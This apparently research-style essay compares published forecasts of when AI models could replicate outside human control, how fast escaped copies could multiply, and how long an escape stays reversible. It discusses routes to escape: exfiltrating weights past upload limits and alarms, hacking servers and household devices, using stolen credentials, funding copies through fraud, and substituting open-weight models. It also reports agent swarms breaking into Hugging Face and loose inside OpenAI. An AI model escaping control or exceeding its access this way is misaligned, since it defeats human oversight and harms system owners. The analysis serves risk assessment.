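Nearly all the published dates are for when a model would first be able to replicate itself. A model could have that ability for years without escaping, and the dates don't indicate how fast an escaped copy would spread or how long defenders would have to respond.

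### Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

The most specific date comes from Zhou and Freeman, who published experiments with TV boxes and emulated devices in October. Small models could not yet match the much larger GLM-5.2, which completed the whole replication test. According to Nolan, the researchers measured how quickly small, freely available models had improved and projected that they would reach GLM-5.2's level at the end of 2026.

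Zhou and Freeman give a date only for this first step, adding that small replicators "may be possible soon after". As The Dispute Index notes, they call the date a rough estimate and make it conditional on small models improving at their historical rate. Nolan's article omits this condition at one point and says that Anthropic expects the gap to close by the end of the year.

Other measurements suggest that the date is reasonable. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. If it was about four months behind the best closed models, as open-weight models typically are, it matched the frontier of February 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming GPU trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, which would put a small model at GLM-5.2's level between August 2026 and February 2027. But this estimate relies on exams, and small models may do worse on a long job where one mistake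 can ruin the result.

Progress may also have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment from November, which found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If small open-weight models had sped up as much, one would have matched GLM-5.2 in late November, less than six weeks after Zhou and Freeman's post, instead of 11 weeks after it, at the end of the year. Nobody seems to have reported such a model by early December, but that is weak evidence against a speed-up, since few people outside Anthropic are likely to have run its tests.

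The end-2026 date is also based on devices that need no login, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on this test and still fail on devices it had to break into.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September about the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet by building a "persistent" botnet, which could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

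Amodei attaches two conditions. The swarm would have to be more capable than July's but about as misaligned, and AI progress would have to keep accelerating. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. ABC News shortened his view to a possibility that "could be only six to 12 months away", which sounds more like a forecast than what he said.

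Amodei gives no calculation for the estimate, and one would be hard to construct because nobody knows how to convert the length of tasks AI agents can complete into a share of the internet's devices. Air and colleagues cite a METR finding that this length doubles roughly every four months, which would multiply it by 2.8 to 8 over 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and the internet has roughly 20 billion connected devices.

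Amodei also doesn't specify where the swarm's models would run, which matters most for hosting. A botnet whose models ran on a developer's servers, as the models behind July's agents did, would stop when the developer cut it off, however many devices it controlled. To keep running, it would need models on other hardware, so his estimate seems to assume either that weights leave the developer's control or that open-weight models are good enough to replace the developer's.

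Misra and Guerrero-Saade object to his reading of the July incident, which they blamed on lax security and negligence. If they are right, companies could fix much of the problem within months. OpenAI has already tightened its network controls. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that the next swarm will have as much freedom as July's did, but it isn't a reason to expect less capable agents.

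Others told ABC News that bots are unlikely to overtake the whole internet because it is so divided. Variety protects against an ordinary worm but is less effective against agents that adapt to each machine, although they would still need time and computing power for every new network. But a swarm could do enormous damage while reaching far less than the entire internet. The faulty security update that grounded flights in 2024 affected about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Amodei's figure for the damage is therefore easier to believe than his description of the takeover.

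Amodei's essay argues for slowing AI development and wants every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. If companies do this and it works, agents should become less misaligned and his conditions would no longer hold. The twelve months could then pass without incident, but that wouldn't show he was wrong to worry.

### Official assessments and surveys

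Official bodies have been more careful about dates. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It had said in April 2025, when it published its RepliBench tests, that the ability "could soon emerge". These judgments concern when models would first gain these abilities, and they are now 10 to 20 months old.

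Nobody seems to have surveyed forecasters on when a model will replicate outside human control. The closest result may be from a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could download and fine-tune a large language model on its own. Coding agents can probably do that already. If so, the researchers were too cautious about one technical part of replication, but the survey provides little evidence of what they thought about other parts, such as finding a host and staying hidden.

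### AI 2027 and a rogue-replication variant

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario of AI development, not necessarily the most likely one. In January 2027 of the story, the safety team at a fictional company finds that its newest model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped, by hacking into AI servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The scenario leaves open how well this would go over the following weeks and gives a date only for the ability. Agent-2 never tries to escape, and Chinese spies steal its weights a month later.

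The story's assumption about chips has held up well. It projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate the stock would have been roughly 18 million at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate of sales was 20 million. The assumption about security was also close. Early in the story, the company is working toward protection against cybercrime gangs and insiders but is still far from protection against states. The most careful real companies are probably at about that stage now.

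Income hardly matters in AI 2027, because Agent-2 would take over servers instead of renting them. Part of that plan had become realistic by February 2026, when Anthropic had a model that could, in most attempts, break into an easily hacked server and install a smaller open-weight model there. No model has done this with frontier weights, which would need several connected servers.

The scenario was too optimistic about detection. In it, an AI monitor notices the theft of Agent-2's weights while the data is moving, and company leaders tell the White House. Real companies were much slower in 2026. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book of that name, note that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May but that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. In August, they add, the public learned that things had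 been much worse than the first announcements implied. All three campaign against building superhuman AI, but their dates broadly agree with OpenAI's and METR's. These agents weren't moving terabytes of weights, though, and a transfer that large should be easier to notice than ordinary web requests.

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of AI 2027 that a LessWrong user posted in May 2025, departs from the original in mid-2026. In it, AI agents that can keep themselves running spread outside human control well before the main events of AI 2027. This requires much more than AI 2027 does, because the agents have to keep finding hardware, and paying for what they can't steal, faster than people remove them. By December 2026 nobody had publicly reported an agent running on its own hardware, so events seem to be behind the variant's schedule, although a successful agent might have gone undiscovered.

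The evidence on income is mixed so far. Claude Mythos 5 failed to get the money to buy a phone number during a misconfigured test, but OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to get into other people's accounts, so they didn't need to pay.

Mowshowitz says that, based on METR's finding on research speed, reality is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and that by a naive extrapolation AI will be able to fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. With faster research, AI would presumably gain the skills for replication sooner. But faster research wouldn't by itself give an escaped copy a server or an income, so one can't assume that every date in the scenario moves forward by the same number of months.

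### From one copy to many

Zhou and Freeman, among the few to publish anything about replication speed, expect small replicators to double within days. If a single copy doubled every three days, there would be about 10 copies after 10 days and 50 after 17.

Even a doubling time of three days may be too short an estimate for hardware as poor as theirs. The 26-billion-parameter model they ran on 15 TV boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, or about 101,000 tokens in three days. To double in that time, a copy would have to take over another 15 boxes and get a model working across them. That leaves about 6,700 tokens to find each box, break into it and fix any mistakes. A coding agent can easily use more than that on a small task. A smaller model on one box would run faster but make more mistakes.

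The Palisade experiment suggests a much faster rate. Its chain of copies across four countries took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make three jumps, or about 54 minutes each. If a third of attempts succeed, as in the main test with that model, and every copy keeps trying without running out of targets, one copy would become 50 in about 12 hours. Nearly all of this speed comes from assuming that targets don't run out. Air and colleagues supplied the targets in their experiment, and they expect suitable ones to be scarce elsewhere.

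Bandwidth, money and the willingness of hosts to rent to it limit how fast a frontier model can replicate. At 100 MB per second, sending the weights of the 5-trillion-parameter model between hosts takes 14 hours. If each finished copy then sends the weights to another host, there could be more than five copies after three rounds, or about 42 hours. Renting enough computing for five copies would cost roughly $21,000 a day at October's price. That is a lot for a freelancer, but the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers in 2021 would cover about seven months. If a host took a week to approve a new customer, that would delay replication far more than the transfer does.

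METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considered what agents might earn over a longer period and found no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. In one example, METR estimated that a 5% share of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in such losses in 2023, which would make a 5% share worth a lower $145 million, enough to rent about 6,000 H100s for a year. Those H100s would hold 94 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model, and each copy can run hundreds of sessions, so the equivalent of thousands of people looks reachable on these assumptions. Millions would take far more hardware than anyone could rent quietly during a shortage.

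METR's analysis doesn't give a date, and it assumes that agents can already steal and keep the proceeds. Aguirre told ABC News that agents could grow in the same two ways, by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin, but he didn't say how long either would take.

### How long an escape stays reversible

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in days or months, of how long people would have to reverse an escape. Amodei's word "persistent" implies that defenders would fail to remove the botnet he describes, but he doesn't say when it would become too late to remove it. The time available depends as much on the defenders as on the model, since they can catch up at any point if they start removing copies faster than new ones appear.

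*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that training, storing and running a large model takes so much computing power that covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. That seems right for thousands of copies but more doubtful for the first few, because eight rented servers look like any other customer's. Those first few copies determine whether the escaped model could survive the loss of any one copy.

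The study also covers replication in which the parent trains a new model instead of copying its own file. Training a frontier model this way in every generation would be much more expensive and conspicuous than copying a 5 TB file. The study's practical experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, so it can't establish how quickly a large model could do the same.

Responders could probably still remove running copies of a frontier model after a fairly long time, because a shortage of suitable servers would limit the number of copies even if the response was slow. Judging by the Conficker worm, small models on household devices could become impractical to remove within weeks. Nobody could be sure of having recovered every stored file, even on the first day.

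### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Question | Type of model | Hardware assumed | Security assumed | Answer | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | First ability | Private frontier model | Hacked AI servers | Weights have already escaped | January 2027 | AI speeds up AI research |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | First ability | Frontier models | Rented machines | Real conditions | Not yet | Every step must work in order, unnoticed |
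| METR, May 2026 | First ability, without weights leaving | Agents inside AI companies | The developer's own | The companies' own monitoring | Small deployments already plausible | Agents already have access |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | First ability | Open-weight models that people set loose | Servers with data center GPUs | One easy flaw per target | "Soon" | Easy targets |
| Amodei, September 2026 | First ability, and partly reversal | Swarm of frontier agents | Not specified | As weak as in July 2026 | March to September 2027 | Progress outruns safeguards |
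| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | First ability | Small open-weight models | Household devices | No login | End of 2026 or soon after | Small models improve at their past rate |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Time to redundancy | Small open-weight models | Household devices | Poorly secured | Doubling in days | Plenty of easy devices |
| METR, 2024 | Time to redundancy and reversal | Rogue agents that support themselves | Bought or rented chips | Police can't find most of them | No date | Income from crime |
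| *Self-Replicating Language Models*, November 2026 | Reversal | Current large models | Large-scale computing | Somebody is looking | Easy to detect for now | Size of the model |

No two rows have the same combination of question, model, hardware and security, so averaging the dates would be meaningless. The security column may matter most, because every estimate that gives a date for an escaped model either assumes the weights are already out or already public, or doesn't specify how they leave.

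### Why the date depends on the kind of model

A model can replicate only once everything it needs is in place, so the relevant date is the latest of several:

possible from = latest of (skill, weights available, suitable hardware, a way to pay for it or take it)

The weights of a small open-weight model are available on the day of release, and the hardware to run it is in people's homes. The remaining obstacle is the model's skill, so Zhou and Freeman could reasonably estimate a date from the trend in skill alone. Better security on cheap devices would push the date back, but millions of old TV boxes will stay in use for years whatever manufacturers do now.

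The theft of frontier weights hardly depends on the model's skill, because humans carry it out, and a government may not need a cloud company's hardware. The theft could happen this year or never, depending on how a few companies' defenses compare with what a few states are willing to try. A state that succeeds can store copies in several buildings within days, and other countries may have no way to reverse the theft except by persuading that state.

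A frontier model that exfiltrates itself needs the skill to get several terabytes past its developer's upload limits and alarms, a host with connected servers, and money or somebody else's account. Because it needs all of these, a forecast of skill can give only the earliest possible date. The other conditions can also become harder to meet. A developer that cuts its upload limit tenfold makes the transfer take ten times as long, and the 2026 chip shortage has made servers harder to rent than they were a year earlier.

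Air and colleagues point out that a capable model could also lower these barriers itself. It might train a smaller imitation of itself, use a different model or find more efficient ways to run. If it used an open-weight model, it wouldn't need to exfiltrate any private weights, and the limits for small open-weight models would then apply. By the earlier estimate from Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models with hacking skills like Astra's could arrive around March or April 2027, near the start of Amodei's window. They would probably be large at first, and each copy would still need a server.
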